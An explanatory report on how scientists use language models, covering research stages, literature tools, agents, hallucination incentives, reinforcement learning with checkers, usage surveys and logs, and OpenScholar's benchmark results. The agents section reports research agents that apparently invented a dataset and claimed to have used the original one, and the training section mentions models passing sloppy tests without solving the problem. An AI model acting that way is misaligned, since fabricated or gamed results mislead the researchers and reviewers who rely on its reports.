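# Language Models in Scientific Research: Current Uses, the Demand for Better Ones, and the Effect on AI Progress

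## What does it mean for a language model to assist research?

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text, code and tool commands in reply to a prompt. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. Scientists use them to search and summarise papers, edit prose, write analysis code and suggest ideas, and some delegate large parts of a project to them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists, and nearly half reported using some form of AI every day.

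A language model can assist research in ways that range from correcting the grammar of an abstract to picking a hypothesis, running the analysis and drafting the paper. How much it helps and how it fails depend on the stage of the research and the software built around the model.

### The stages of a project

Most research projects pass through seven stages, though rarely in strict order: choosing a question, reading, designing a study, experimenting or computing, analysing, writing, and reviewing. Suppose a microbiologist notices that a bacterium from the soil of an old copper mine survives metal concentrations that kill its close relatives, and she wants to know why.

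She could ask a model for a list of possible explanations, or she could suggest her own, that a protein in the cell membrane pumps copper out, and ask what would count against it. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who all work for OpenAI or under contract to it, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. They found that scientists exploring a direction often ask the model to propose what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually supply the idea and ask the model to refine or evaluate it.

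Next she reads the literature. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four steps: finding the relevant articles, interpreting each one, synthesising across them and proposing future work. The study tested several tools against a published review of 102 articles on a weather pattern. The tools helped with finding and reading articles but did not synthesise them effectively. So it is safer for her to ask a model to find papers on copper pumps than to ask it to synthesise their findings.

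She plans to delete the gene for the suspected pump and compare how the altered and the normal bacteria grow at several copper concentrations. A model could draft the protocol, suggest controls and estimate how many repeats she needs, but somebody would still have to grow the bacteria. 张 (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a July 2026 test in which Biomni, a system from the start-up Phylo, planned a gene-insertion experiment from the choice of sequence to the check for success, leaving only the bench work. That bench work can be substantial. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, told the newspaper that such protocols look complete but are often unreliable, and compared them to a soufflé recipe in the hands of an inexperienced cook. If the microbiologist's project were a computer simulation, a model could run the experiment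 as well.

Once she has growth readings, she could ask for code that fits a curve to each culture and tests whether the difference exceeds chance. When she writes the paper, she could ask for a draft of the methods section or a plainer abstract. Before submitting it, she could ask the model to read the manuscript as a hostile referee would. The journal's referee may also use a model to assess it. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used AI to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid it in peer review.

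### Four forms of help

The simplest form is the chatbot, a language model used turn by turn in conversation. The microbiologist types a question or pastes in a paragraph, and the model composes a reply from the prompt and what it learned in training. She carries out each next step herself, judging the answer, copying the code into her own software, running it, and coming back with the error message. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests.

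A literature tool adds retrieval, which means it fetches documents from a database and places them in the model's input so that the model can base its answer on them. The user supplies a question and sometimes a collection of papers, and the model writes an answer with links to its sources. *Gemini for Science*, which Kohli and Matias wrote on Google's behalf, describes the company's Literature Insights tool, which also arranges the papers it finds into tables with columns the user chooses. The reader still has to open the papers, because a link does not guarantee that the passage supports the claim or that the search found the most important article.

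An agent is a language model in a loop. The model issues a command, the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Given data and a goal by the user, a coding agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and continues without a prompt at each step. A Russian news report, *ИИ научился самостоятельно создавать научные модели* (2026), summarises how researchers in Tübingen would apply the method to scientific modelling. The agent receives a description of the system and the experimental data, proposes several sets of equations, writes code for them, runs simulations, compares the output with the observations and revises, favouring simpler equations that fit well. The scientist then has to decide how to interpret a good fit, since different mechanisms can reproduce the same data.

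A research agent is one or more language models set up to carry a task through several stages, such as reading, hypothesis, analysis and write-up. It may be given only a broad aim. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinating agent hands work to specialist agents while a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* covers a more autonomous experiment, in which people set only the broad themes and 936 agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Each agent typically took one study from literature review to publication.

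Reading the final paper is not enough to check an agent's research, because so much of the work happens out of sight. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues tested two research agents and found that both sometimes seemed to invent a dataset, analyse it, and state in the report that they had used the original dataset. Shah wants journals to audit the code and logs as well as the paper.

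Products often combine several of these forms. Other classifications are possible. For example, the survey *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) sorts language models by role, as assistant, collaborator, scientist or evaluator. Sorting by form is useful because it shows how many steps the software takes before a person looks at the result.

### Why language models produce fluent errors

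If the chatbot gives the microbiologist a reference on copper pumps with a plausible title and a real journal, but the article does not exist, the reference is a fabricated citation. The term also covers references to real works that do not contain what the model attributes to them.

Part of the cause is how models learn. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that this text doesn't label statements as true or false. A large model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows consistent patterns, but no pattern lets it work out a stranger's birthday. If that birthday appeared rarely or never in the training text, the model can only produce something that looks like a date. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one author's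 doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. Citations are prone to the same error because they have a regular format, but the format doesn't determine which author wrote which title in which year.

Benchmark scoring makes this worse. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, then a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than leaving a blank. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, a guess earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than a blank only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty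 of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

OpenAI's results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, show how much the rule matters:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, but a researcher who has to trace every false statement would much prefer the other model. Retrieval helps when a model lacks a fact, because it puts that fact in the input, but it doesn't change the incentive to guess.

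### Checkable tasks and reinforcement learning

Fluent errors do less harm when catching them doesn't depend on the reader's alertness. A checkable task is one whose result a program or a person can score easily and reliably, such as code that must pass tests or a proof that a program can verify. On such a task, a model can make a thousand attempts, and the checker will find the good one even if the other 999 are worthless. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that methods of this sort have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, she writes, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In the copper project, the microbiologist can test the curve-fitting code in seconds on made-up data with a known answer, but needs weeks at the bench to find out whether the pump explains the bacterium's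 tolerance.

When a task's results are easy to check, developers can also train models on it through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes this from two other kinds of training that follow pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good examples. In preference tuning, it moves towards answers that people like, often as estimated by a second, learned model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that second model with a program, such as a unit test, which checks whether a piece of code behaves as it should.

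One common method, GRPO, works by comparison within a group. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, the checker scores each, and the algorithm makes the better-than-average attempts more likely in future and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from, so the problems must lie within the model's occasional reach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general objective, which amounts to maximising

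average of verify(*y*, *y*\*) − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

Here *y* is the model's attempt, *y*\* is the known correct answer, and "verify" is the checker's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's outputs have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the one training started from. β sets how heavily training penalizes that drift.

Developers can repeat the cycle at great scale because no person has to rate the answers, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises. The weak point is the checker. A model may learn to pass sloppy tests without solving the problem, and a checker can reject a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting. In a training run by Verma, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a sensible standard, which is that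 the reward can be imperfect if it is reliable enough that optimising it improves performance on the real task. Unit tests often meet that standard, but it is much harder to write a checker for whether a research question was worth asking.

### Specialised scientific models

Much of AI's reputation in science comes from systems that are not language models. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and its developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. It cannot summarise an article or draft a protocol. Codreanu and colleagues catalogued more than 2,600 specialised models, in fields from materials discovery to weather forecasting, and found that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models to predict, generate and classify the data of their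 own field.

A language model can call a specialised model as a tool. In the copper project, the language model would write a command containing the pump protein's sequence, a structure-prediction model would compute the likely shape, and the language model would read the output and explain it or write the next command. Anthropic's workbench connects to Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict molecular structures, and to Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Google's equivalent draws on the AlphaFold Database. An accurate structure in the final report is therefore evidence of the structure model's accuracy, and only weak evidence of how well the language model understands biology.

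### From ChatGPT to the science workbenches

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it passed a million users within a week, according to the trade publication MarketScale. In an early academic experiment, Greene and Pividori used OpenAI's models to revise scholarly manuscripts, with a person in charge of every step.

By 2025 developers were promoting systems that searched the literature and carried out further research steps on their own. Undark reports that at least three organisations publicised their first "AI-generated" results that year: Sakana AI, Autoscience and FutureHouse. FutureHouse's agent Robin searched published work, identified a candidate drug for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments and analysed the data. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025) reports that in October Anthropic connected its model to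 software that laboratories already used.

AI companies launched products for scientists in quick succession in 2026. In January OpenAI released Prism, which places ChatGPT inside an editor for LaTeX, the typesetting system in which many scientists write their papers (Design Compass, *ChatGPT Prism*, 2026). OpenAI's life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, followed in April, according to *Researchers say Anthropic’s release of Claude Science will help speed up drug* (Poltorak, 2026). In May *Nature* published papers on Robin and on Google's hypothesis-generating agent Co-Scientist, and Google announced its Gemini for Science tools the day the Co-Scientist paper appeared. Anthropic released Claude Science on 30 June, and OpenAI released Rosalind Workbench on 28 August. This sequence of releases led Torres (2026), writing in the AI-in-science newsletter *No. 024*, to call scientist-branded tools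 a product category.

A workbench combines a language model, scientific databases, computing power and specialised models in one application. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches "AI workbench" for scientists using Claude* quotes Anthropic describing Claude Science as "a public beta app, not a model". A workbench's launch date is therefore when a company packaged these abilities for scientists, which may be well after the underlying models acquired them.

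## How many researchers use language models, and for which tasks?

Most researchers have used a language model for work, but far fewer use one every day, and only a minority let one write and run an analysis. The evidence comes from surveys, AI companies' logs of what people type into their products, and the wording of published papers. The figures can look inconsistent. For example, OpenAI reported that 68 per cent of the scientists it studied used ChatGPT to develop ideas, but only about 7 per cent of the requests in one of its earlier samples were for ideas.

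### Surveys and the questions they ask

The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,999 researchers and clinicians in 123 countries between December 2023 and February 2024. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI is already firmly anchored in science, according to survey*, 54 per cent had used AI but only 31 per cent used it for work. Work use was higher among researchers (37 per cent) than clinicians (26 per cent), and higher in China (39 per cent) than in the United States (30 per cent) or India (22 per cent). Non-users mostly cited a lack of time to learn it. In Elsevier's 2025 survey, 58 per cent of respondents had used AI tools for work, about 20 percentage points above the earlier figure for researchers.

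In a 2025 survey by Wiley, another publisher, 84 per cent of researchers used AI, but that headline figure counts any use at all. Only 62 per cent used it for research or publication tasks, so about a quarter of the AI users (22 of every 84) used it only for other purposes. The 62 per cent figure is the one to compare with Elsevier's 58 per cent.

Survey questions about "AI" can also cover tools other than language models. A biologist who runs AlphaFold every day could report daily AI use without ever opening a chatbot. In the Google-led survey by Codreanu and colleagues, nearly half of scientists reported using AI daily, but they used specialised models about as much as coding assistants, so some of that daily use may not involve language models. Fewer researchers report using AI when the question is narrower. In a Springer Nature survey from December 2025, only about 23 per cent used it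 to search for content.

A survey can also overstate AI use if users are more likely than non-users to respond. Suppose half of all researchers use AI, and users are twice as likely to reply. Two-thirds of the replies will then come from users, so the survey's estimate will be 67 per cent instead of 50. Collecting ten times as many replies would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this error.

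Even honest respondents may generalise badly about their own habits. To reduce this problem, a 2025 survey of research scientists who program asked each AI user to describe one specific recent use, which is easier to remember accurately than a year of work. It then asked them to rate their confidence in doing the task alone and in the tool's ability to do it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analyses the 527 accounts. The organisers distributed the survey through a shareable link, so the response rate is unknown, and only people who already used AI tools for programming saw this part of it. The accounts can therefore show how AI users work, but not how many researchers use AI.

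### Coding agents in the social sciences

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) gives a much more detailed breakdown for quantitative social scientists. The company, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, surveyed 1,260 of them in February and March 2026. Economists, political scientists and sociologists each made up about a fifth of the sample, and management researchers and psychologists made up slightly smaller shares. About 40 per cent of respondents were full or associate professors, 25 per cent assistant professors and 30 per cent doctoral students.

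Eighty-one per cent of respondents said they had used generative AI models to aid their research, but only 20 per cent regularly used a coding agent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts any previous use and the second counts only use more than once a week. A sociologist who uses Claude Code twice a month would count in the 81 per cent but not in the 20. The second question also covered only tools that run in the command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions, so it left out anyone who used agents solely through a desktop application.

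Both of those choices lower the 20 per cent figure. The recruitment probably raises it, because Anthropic invited people to a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts. The respondents looked fairly similar to an earlier sample who had received a more generic invitation, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, Anthropic expects that they use language models more, and think better of them, than the people who ignored the email. The offer may also help explain why, among coding agent users, 86 per cent reported using Claude Code and 31 per cent OpenAI's Codex.

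The use of coding agents varies widely between fields. Among economists, 39 per cent used them, as did 25 per cent of political scientists, but only 6 per cent of researchers in public health, 6 per cent in communication and 4 per cent in education. The sample included few researchers from the last three fields, so their percentages are imprecise. Researchers in these fields are also less likely to use AI at all, though the gap is smaller.

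Junior researchers also used coding agents more than senior ones. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them every week, compared with less than half that share of tenured professors. Anthropic suggests this is because junior researchers are more comfortable with the technology, handle the code and data themselves, and face more pressure to publish.

Researchers with typically male names used coding agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names. (Anthropic inferred gender from names, which will misclassify some people.) The gap persisted among people in the same discipline and at the same career stage, and it was slightly larger among those who had already tried AI for research. So it isn't fully explained by women working in fields with less code or being less likely to have tried AI. Researchers at top universities were 40 per cent more likely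 than others to use coding agents.

Researchers most commonly used AI to write code for analysing quantitative data. Among AI users, 97 per cent of those who used coding agents and 77 per cent of the rest generated code with AI. The next most common use was editing prose, followed by getting advice on methods and background on earlier research. Only a third of all AI users had ever used a model to draft prose, and this was common only among economists and management researchers.

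Anthropic also compared how much work people had produced in the previous six months. After adjusting for discipline, career stage and the week each person answered, it found that coding agent users had started about 10 per cent more empirical projects and posted about 75 per cent more working papers than other respondents. They had also sent out more grant proposals. The difference in working papers was about half a paper per person, which implies that the others posted only about two-thirds of a paper each. Anthropic found no evidence that coding agent users submitted more new papers to journals.

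None of this shows that the agents caused the extra output. People chose whether to adopt them, and early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. Having more projects could also have led people to adopt the agents, since someone with five empirical projects has more reason to learn a coding agent than someone with one. The survey went out about two months after a burst of interest in Claude Code began in late December 2025, but the output figures go back to the previous summer or autumn. If many users adopted it during that burst, they did some of the counted work without it. Anthropic is running an experiment that assigns access to Claude Code at random, which should provide much stronger evidence than the survey about whether it increases output. The comparison also counts projects and papers without measuring their quality.

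### OpenAI's usage logs

A usage log doesn't depend on users' memory because it records what they typed. But it covers only one company's products, and the company has to infer which users are scientists and what each message was for.

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026) draws on a random sample of anonymised ChatGPT conversations from 2025. OpenAI counted a message as advanced science or mathematics if it was research-oriented and needed graduate- or research-level expertise to answer. The number of such messages grew by about 47 per cent over the year, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million a week, and they came from roughly 1.3 million weekly users. These users sent about three and a half times as many messages as typical ChatGPT users, and nearly twelve times as many about coding.

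OpenAI counted the 1.3 million users by how difficult their messages were, whatever their jobs. The group therefore includes students and engineers, and leaves out scientists who only ask for help with an email. For this reason, the figure can't be divided by the world's total number of scientists to find the share who use ChatGPT every week. That calculation would give about a sixth, since the same document cites a UNESCO figure that about 0.1 per cent of the world's population, or some eight million people, are scientists.

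Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ma cosa chiedono gli scienziati all'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) gives the breakdown from the report's charts. Computer science and data science accounted for 19.8 per cent of the advanced questions, followed by:

- the life sciences, 17.6 per cent
- engineering, 12 per cent
- mathematics and statistics, 10.9 per cent
- medicine, 9.8 per cent
- psychology and neuroscience, 8.9 per cent
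- chemistry, 8.1 per cent
- physics and astronomy, 6.1 per cent
- the earth sciences, 3.6 per cent.

These shares partly reflect how many people work in each field, so they don't show that a computer scientist is more likely to use ChatGPT than a geologist. Technical writing was the most common task, at 20.5 per cent of conversations. Searching for information made up 11 per cent, calculations 5.4 per cent, feedback on the user's own papers 3.5 per cent and translation 3 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) also ranked writing and communication first.

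In July OpenAI published a second set of figures in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which announced free accounts for academics. It repeats the January totals of 1.3 million users and 8.4 million messages, so it doesn't show whether use grew during 2026. The new figures cover requests made between 21 June and 20 July and separate ChatGPT from Codex. Researchers mostly used ChatGPT to question ideas, acquire knowledge and communicate findings, and Codex to write code and analyse results. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) cites the ChatGPT shares as over 35 per cent for reading, over 30 per cent for writing and 7 per cent for developing ideas. Scientists' use of AI for analysis barely shows in the ChatGPT figures because much of that work has moved to Codex.

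In the July data, most of researchers' requests were for tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person less than four hours. Among the heaviest users, the top fifth within each field, nearly 7 per cent of requests were for tasks of four hours or more, compared with 3.5 per cent among their peers.

### The November study

Liao and colleagues could be more certain who their users were, because everyone in the study had applied for the free academic plan and worked at a university or similar institution. The 1,819 scientists, in seven fields from biology to physics, sent an average of about 320 scientific messages each through ChatGPT and Codex, for a total of more than 580,000.

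An automatic tool sorted the messages by research activity, and the team saw only the resulting labels, not the messages or the replies. Al Bayan (2026) reports that outside researchers criticised this arrangement. It protects the scientists' privacy, but no human could check whether the tool had sorted the messages correctly. For example, nobody could tell if it had labelled half the requests for literature summaries as requests for ideas.

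Reading and learning made up 28 per cent of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication made up 27 per cent, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026). The study calculated the shares for each person and then averaged them, so heavy and light users count equally. If one scientist sends 900 messages, 10 per cent of them about reading, and another sends 100, 50 per cent of them about reading, their average share is 30 per cent, but reading makes up only 14 per cent of their combined messages. The July figures are shares of all requests, so a difference of a few points between July and November needn't mean that anyone changed their habits.

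In the same study, 251 of the scientists, about one in seven, estimated that AI let them do work of the same quality about 1.9 times as fast. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports that research coding would have taken almost three times as long without AI, and coming up with ideas twice as long. But about 45 per cent said that having to check or correct the answers limited the benefit.

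These estimates are respondents' guesses about how the same job would have gone without help. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, doubts them because he thinks people, especially AI enthusiasts, are poor judges of their own productivity. The people in this study had applied for free AI accounts, so many of them were probably enthusiasts. Measured effects on speed and output are sometimes less favorable.

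The study's most quoted number, that 98 per cent of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery, is even weaker evidence of anything that has happened, because it is a forecast about an imaginary discovery. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), respondents imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and then said when they would expect it with AI. Around half said three to six years sooner.

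### Why 68 per cent and 7 per cent can both be right

In the November study, 68 per cent of the scientists used ChatGPT for ideas, but only about 7 per cent of the ChatGPT requests in the summer sample were for ideas.

To count as having used ChatGPT for ideas, a scientist had to send at least three messages on the subject during the study, which is less than 1 per cent of the average of about 320 messages per person. Suppose 100 scientists send 300 messages each. If 68 of them send exactly three messages about ideas and the other 32 send none, the share of people is 68 per cent, but the share of messages is 0.7 per cent. If the 68 send about 31 each, the share of people is still 68 per cent, but the share of messages is 7 per cent. The share of people also rises the longer a study runs, because more occasional users reach their third message, while the share of messages can stay the same.

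The two samples also differ in other ways, so the figures needn't match exactly. The summer figure covers scientific requests to ChatGPT in general, while the November one covers members of the academic plan and includes Codex. Still, both figures fit the simplest interpretation, which is that most scientists on ChatGPT sometimes use it to think about what to study, but most of their messages are about other things.

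The number of messages about ideas doesn't measure their importance, since one message that changes a scientist's question could matter more than two hundred that tidy her paragraphs. Zhidongxi reports that in about 36 per cent of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had, and in about 35 per cent they brought a specific question for it to work on. They asked it to propose the research question in only about 23 per cent. The remaining 6 per cent or so fitted none of these groups. Chris Liao, who co-wrote the study, told *Nature* that an important open question is how many of the model's ideas end up in finished papers.

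### A different picture from Gemini

Tasks rank rather differently in Google's logs. Codreanu and colleagues began with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini. They used one classifier to remove private and educational use, then kept only the occupations in which research is common. Since many people in those occupations are not scientists, they used a further classifier to pick out the scientific work. Analysis and modelling made up 42 per cent of scientific use and communication only 14 per cent, as cited by Bianchini and Coroama.

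Gemini's logs may show more analysis and ChatGPT's more writing partly because the two companies count use differently. Google's sample includes its API, which lets other software call the model. A program that sends Gemini ten thousand data records to label could leave as many log entries as a whole department asking for help with its abstracts. The companies also classify tasks differently, so a request to explain a statistical method might count as learning for one and analysis for the other. Until someone applies the same classifier to both sets of logs, the safest conclusion is that reading, writing and analysis each account for a large share of use, and that their order depends on the product and on how tasks are counted.

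Scientists account for a larger share of Gemini use than of the workforce, and use is higher in countries with larger scientific workforces. But neither company's logs include researchers' work with rival models.

### Estimates from the wording of papers

Published papers offer evidence of model use that doesn't depend on an AI company or on anyone's memory. Most journals that allow authors to use models require them to disclose it, but few authors do, according to Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen quoted by 许. Researchers therefore estimate the use of models from the words in the papers.

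Language models use certain words unusually often, and some of those words, such as "intricate", became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. Measuring this shift across thousands of abstracts is much easier than telling whether a model wrote a particular one, because plenty of people used "intricate" before 2022.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), treated the sentences in new papers as a mixture. They took the frequencies of words in human writing from papers that predate ChatGPT, and the frequencies in model writing from passages that a language model had composed on the same material. If α is the fraction of sentences that a model has substantially changed, then for any word

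frequency in new papers = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in model text

Suppose a word occurs in 1 per cent of human sentences, 9 per cent of model sentences, and 2.6 per cent of the sentences in this year's papers. Then α is (2.6 − 1) / (9 − 1), or 20 per cent. The actual method uses many words at once and finds the value of α that makes the observed text most probable.

The team applied this method to about 1.1 million preprints and journal papers from January 2020 to September 2024. By the end of that period, the estimated share of sentences reworked by a model had reached 22 per cent in computer science, and up to 9 per cent in mathematics and in the *Nature* family of journals. An estimate of 22 per cent could mean that about a fifth of authors had a model rework all their text, or that every author had it rework about a fifth.

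Researchers at Tübingen and Northwestern used a simpler method on 14 million abstracts from PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature. They projected how often each word would have appeared in recent abstracts if earlier trends had continued, then looked for words that appeared more often than that. If a word was projected to appear in 2 per cent of abstracts but appears in 12 per cent, something new has affected at least 10 per cent of them. The true share may be higher, because a model can rework an abstract without using that word. According to The Decoder, the researchers found that language models had affected at least 10 per cent of abstracts, and as many as 35 per cent in some groups, with high values in China, South Korea and information technology. These figures can only apply to the most recent abstracts, since most of the 14 million date from before ChatGPT, although The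 Decoder describes the 10 per cent as a share of them all.

Either method can underestimate or overestimate how much researchers use models. Careful authors began deleting "delve" once it became known as a sign of model use, and newer models may prefer different words from those in the reference text, so some use goes undetected. People who read a lot of model prose may also start to write like it, which would make estimates too high. And a model that translated a Korean author's own draft can leave the same traces as one that composed the text from a few notes, though most editors would regard the two quite differently.

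The wording estimates also end in 2024, before much of the growth that the surveys and logs show. They don't measure the use of language models for coding, reading or generating ideas, because these uses don't leave characteristic words in a paper.

### Who does what on a team

Many journals ask authors to state who contributed to each of 14 roles, such as software, data curation or supervision. Bianchini and Coroama studied these statements in 117,211 articles that *PLOS ONE* published between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, fewer authors contributed to each role than expected from earlier trends, particularly in developing the concept, carrying out the research and writing it up. Individual authors also took on a narrower range of roles, and their roles overlapped less.

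This is what we would expect if researchers who used to ask a colleague for help with code now ask a model. The changes were concentrated in newly formed teams and were smaller in groups whose members had all worked together before. But the contribution statements don't record who used a language model. The study compares papers from before and after a date, and other things changed in science around the end of 2022, including the return to normal work after the pandemic. The results are suggestive evidence of how research teams are adapting, but they don't measure how many researchers use AI.

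### Tasks by how common they are

The table lists uses roughly from most to least common, based on the share of people where that figure is available. The figures come from different populations, so a difference of a few percentage points between rows means little.

| Task | Share of people | Share of messages or requests |
|---|---|---|
| Writing analysis code | 97% of coding agent users and 77% of other AI users in the social sciences (Anthropic) | 42% on Gemini, for all analysis and modelling (Bianchini and Coroama) |
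| Editing and other writing | Editing is the second most common use in the social sciences (Anthropic) | 27% on ChatGPT and Codex (Zhidongxi); 14% on Gemini (Bianchini and Coroama) |
| Reading and learning | No comparable figure | 28% on ChatGPT and Codex (Zhidongxi) |
| Developing ideas | 68% of scientists on OpenAI's academic plan (Zhidongxi) | About 7% on ChatGPT (Bianchini and Coroama) |
| Drafting prose | A third of AI users in the social sciences (Anthropic) | No comparable figure |
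| Assessing manuscripts | Over a quarter of scientists on OpenAI's academic plan (许) | No comparable figure |
| Searching for content | About 23% of researchers (Springer Nature) | 11% of advanced science conversations on ChatGPT (Il Sole 24 Ore) |
| Using a coding agent more than once a week | 20% of social scientists surveyed (Anthropic) | No comparable figure |
| Doing or checking calculations | No comparable figure | 5.4% of advanced science conversations on ChatGPT (Il Sole 24 Ore) |
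| Translating | No comparable figure | 3% of advanced science conversations on ChatGPT (Il Sole 24 Ore) |

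## How well do models find, summarise and write up research?

Reading and writing account for more than half of scientists' messages to ChatGPT. Literature tools can find relevant papers and write readable summaries, but they miss many papers an expert would cite, and the papers they do cite don't always support the claims. Models also invent references, and thousands of these have reached published articles.

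### How a literature tool answers a question

OpenScholar, a literature tool from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example because its developers published the code, models and data. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *OpenScholar*, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* announced the journal version in February 2026. Suppose the microbiologist with the copper-tolerant bacterium asks OpenScholar how soil bacteria survive high concentrations of copper.

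The tool starts by rewriting her question as keywords, because one of the indexes it searches handles long questions poorly. An error in this step can make the search miss a whole body of work. For example, if the keywords are "copper pump" and the relevant papers use "P-type ATPase", the name of a protein family that includes many such pumps, the search may not find them.

OpenScholar then searches three places. The main one is a store of 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word passages. A small model has converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and OpenScholar fetches the 100 passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. It adds the ten most-cited papers for each keyword from Semantic Scholar, Ai2's index of the literature, and ten results from a web search. For paywalled papers, it can retrieve the abstract at most. Choosing papers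 by citation count also favours older work.

Next, another model reads the question alongside each candidate passage and scores the passage's relevance. The software keeps at most three passages from any one paper and gives some weight to citation counts. In the developers' tests, when a question required several papers, the writing model received only the top ten passages, so a crucial passage ranked eleventh would not have affected the answer.

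The writing model reads those passages and drafts an answer, citing each passage it uses. Because it sees only extracts, it can miss a qualification elsewhere in the paper. It can also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the passages. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* lists this among the main risks of such tools, along with citing studies that don't exist and crediting findings to the wrong source. OpenScholar's model writes up to three comments on its first draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises.

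Finally, the model checks that the passages support each claim that needs a source, and adds missing citations. This check can miss errors, because a model that misread a passage while drafting may misread it again. Adding a citation to a finished sentence can also lead to bad citations, as it does for careless human authors, because the model is looking for a source to fit the claim.

Other tools vary these steps. *Medea*, an agent for drug discovery, searches two databases and removes duplicates by comparing exact titles and DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications. If a preprint's title changed before a journal published it, *Medea* could treat the two versions as independent studies.

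### OpenScholar's results

To test the tool, Asai and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. For 100 of the computer science questions, experts also listed the key points a good answer must contain, an average of 4.4 per question. These points counted for 60 per cent of an answer's score, and general qualities such as length and use of citations counted for the rest. A language model marked the answers.

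A separate citation score combines precision, *P*, the share of citations that support their sentence and are needed there, with recall, *R*, the share of claims that have adequate support. The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a tool can't score well by citing only one safe claim or by attaching a reference to everything. The results for the 100 questions, out of 100 points, were:

| System | Answer score | Citation score |
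|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with simple retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o with the full OpenScholar process | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| OpenScholar with its own small model | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| PaperQA2, a rival literature agent | 45.6 | 48.0 |

Retrieval made the biggest difference to the citations. Without it, 79 per cent of the papers GPT-4o cited in computer science and 95 per cent of those it cited in biomedicine did not exist, whereas all the papers OpenScholar's small model cited were real. When the developers removed the ranking step from OpenScholar's GPT-4o version, its citation score fell from 39.5 to 22.9. Even the best systems scored below 50 on citations, though the measure is somewhat harsh, since it can mark a sentence as unsupported when the citation is in the sentence next to it.

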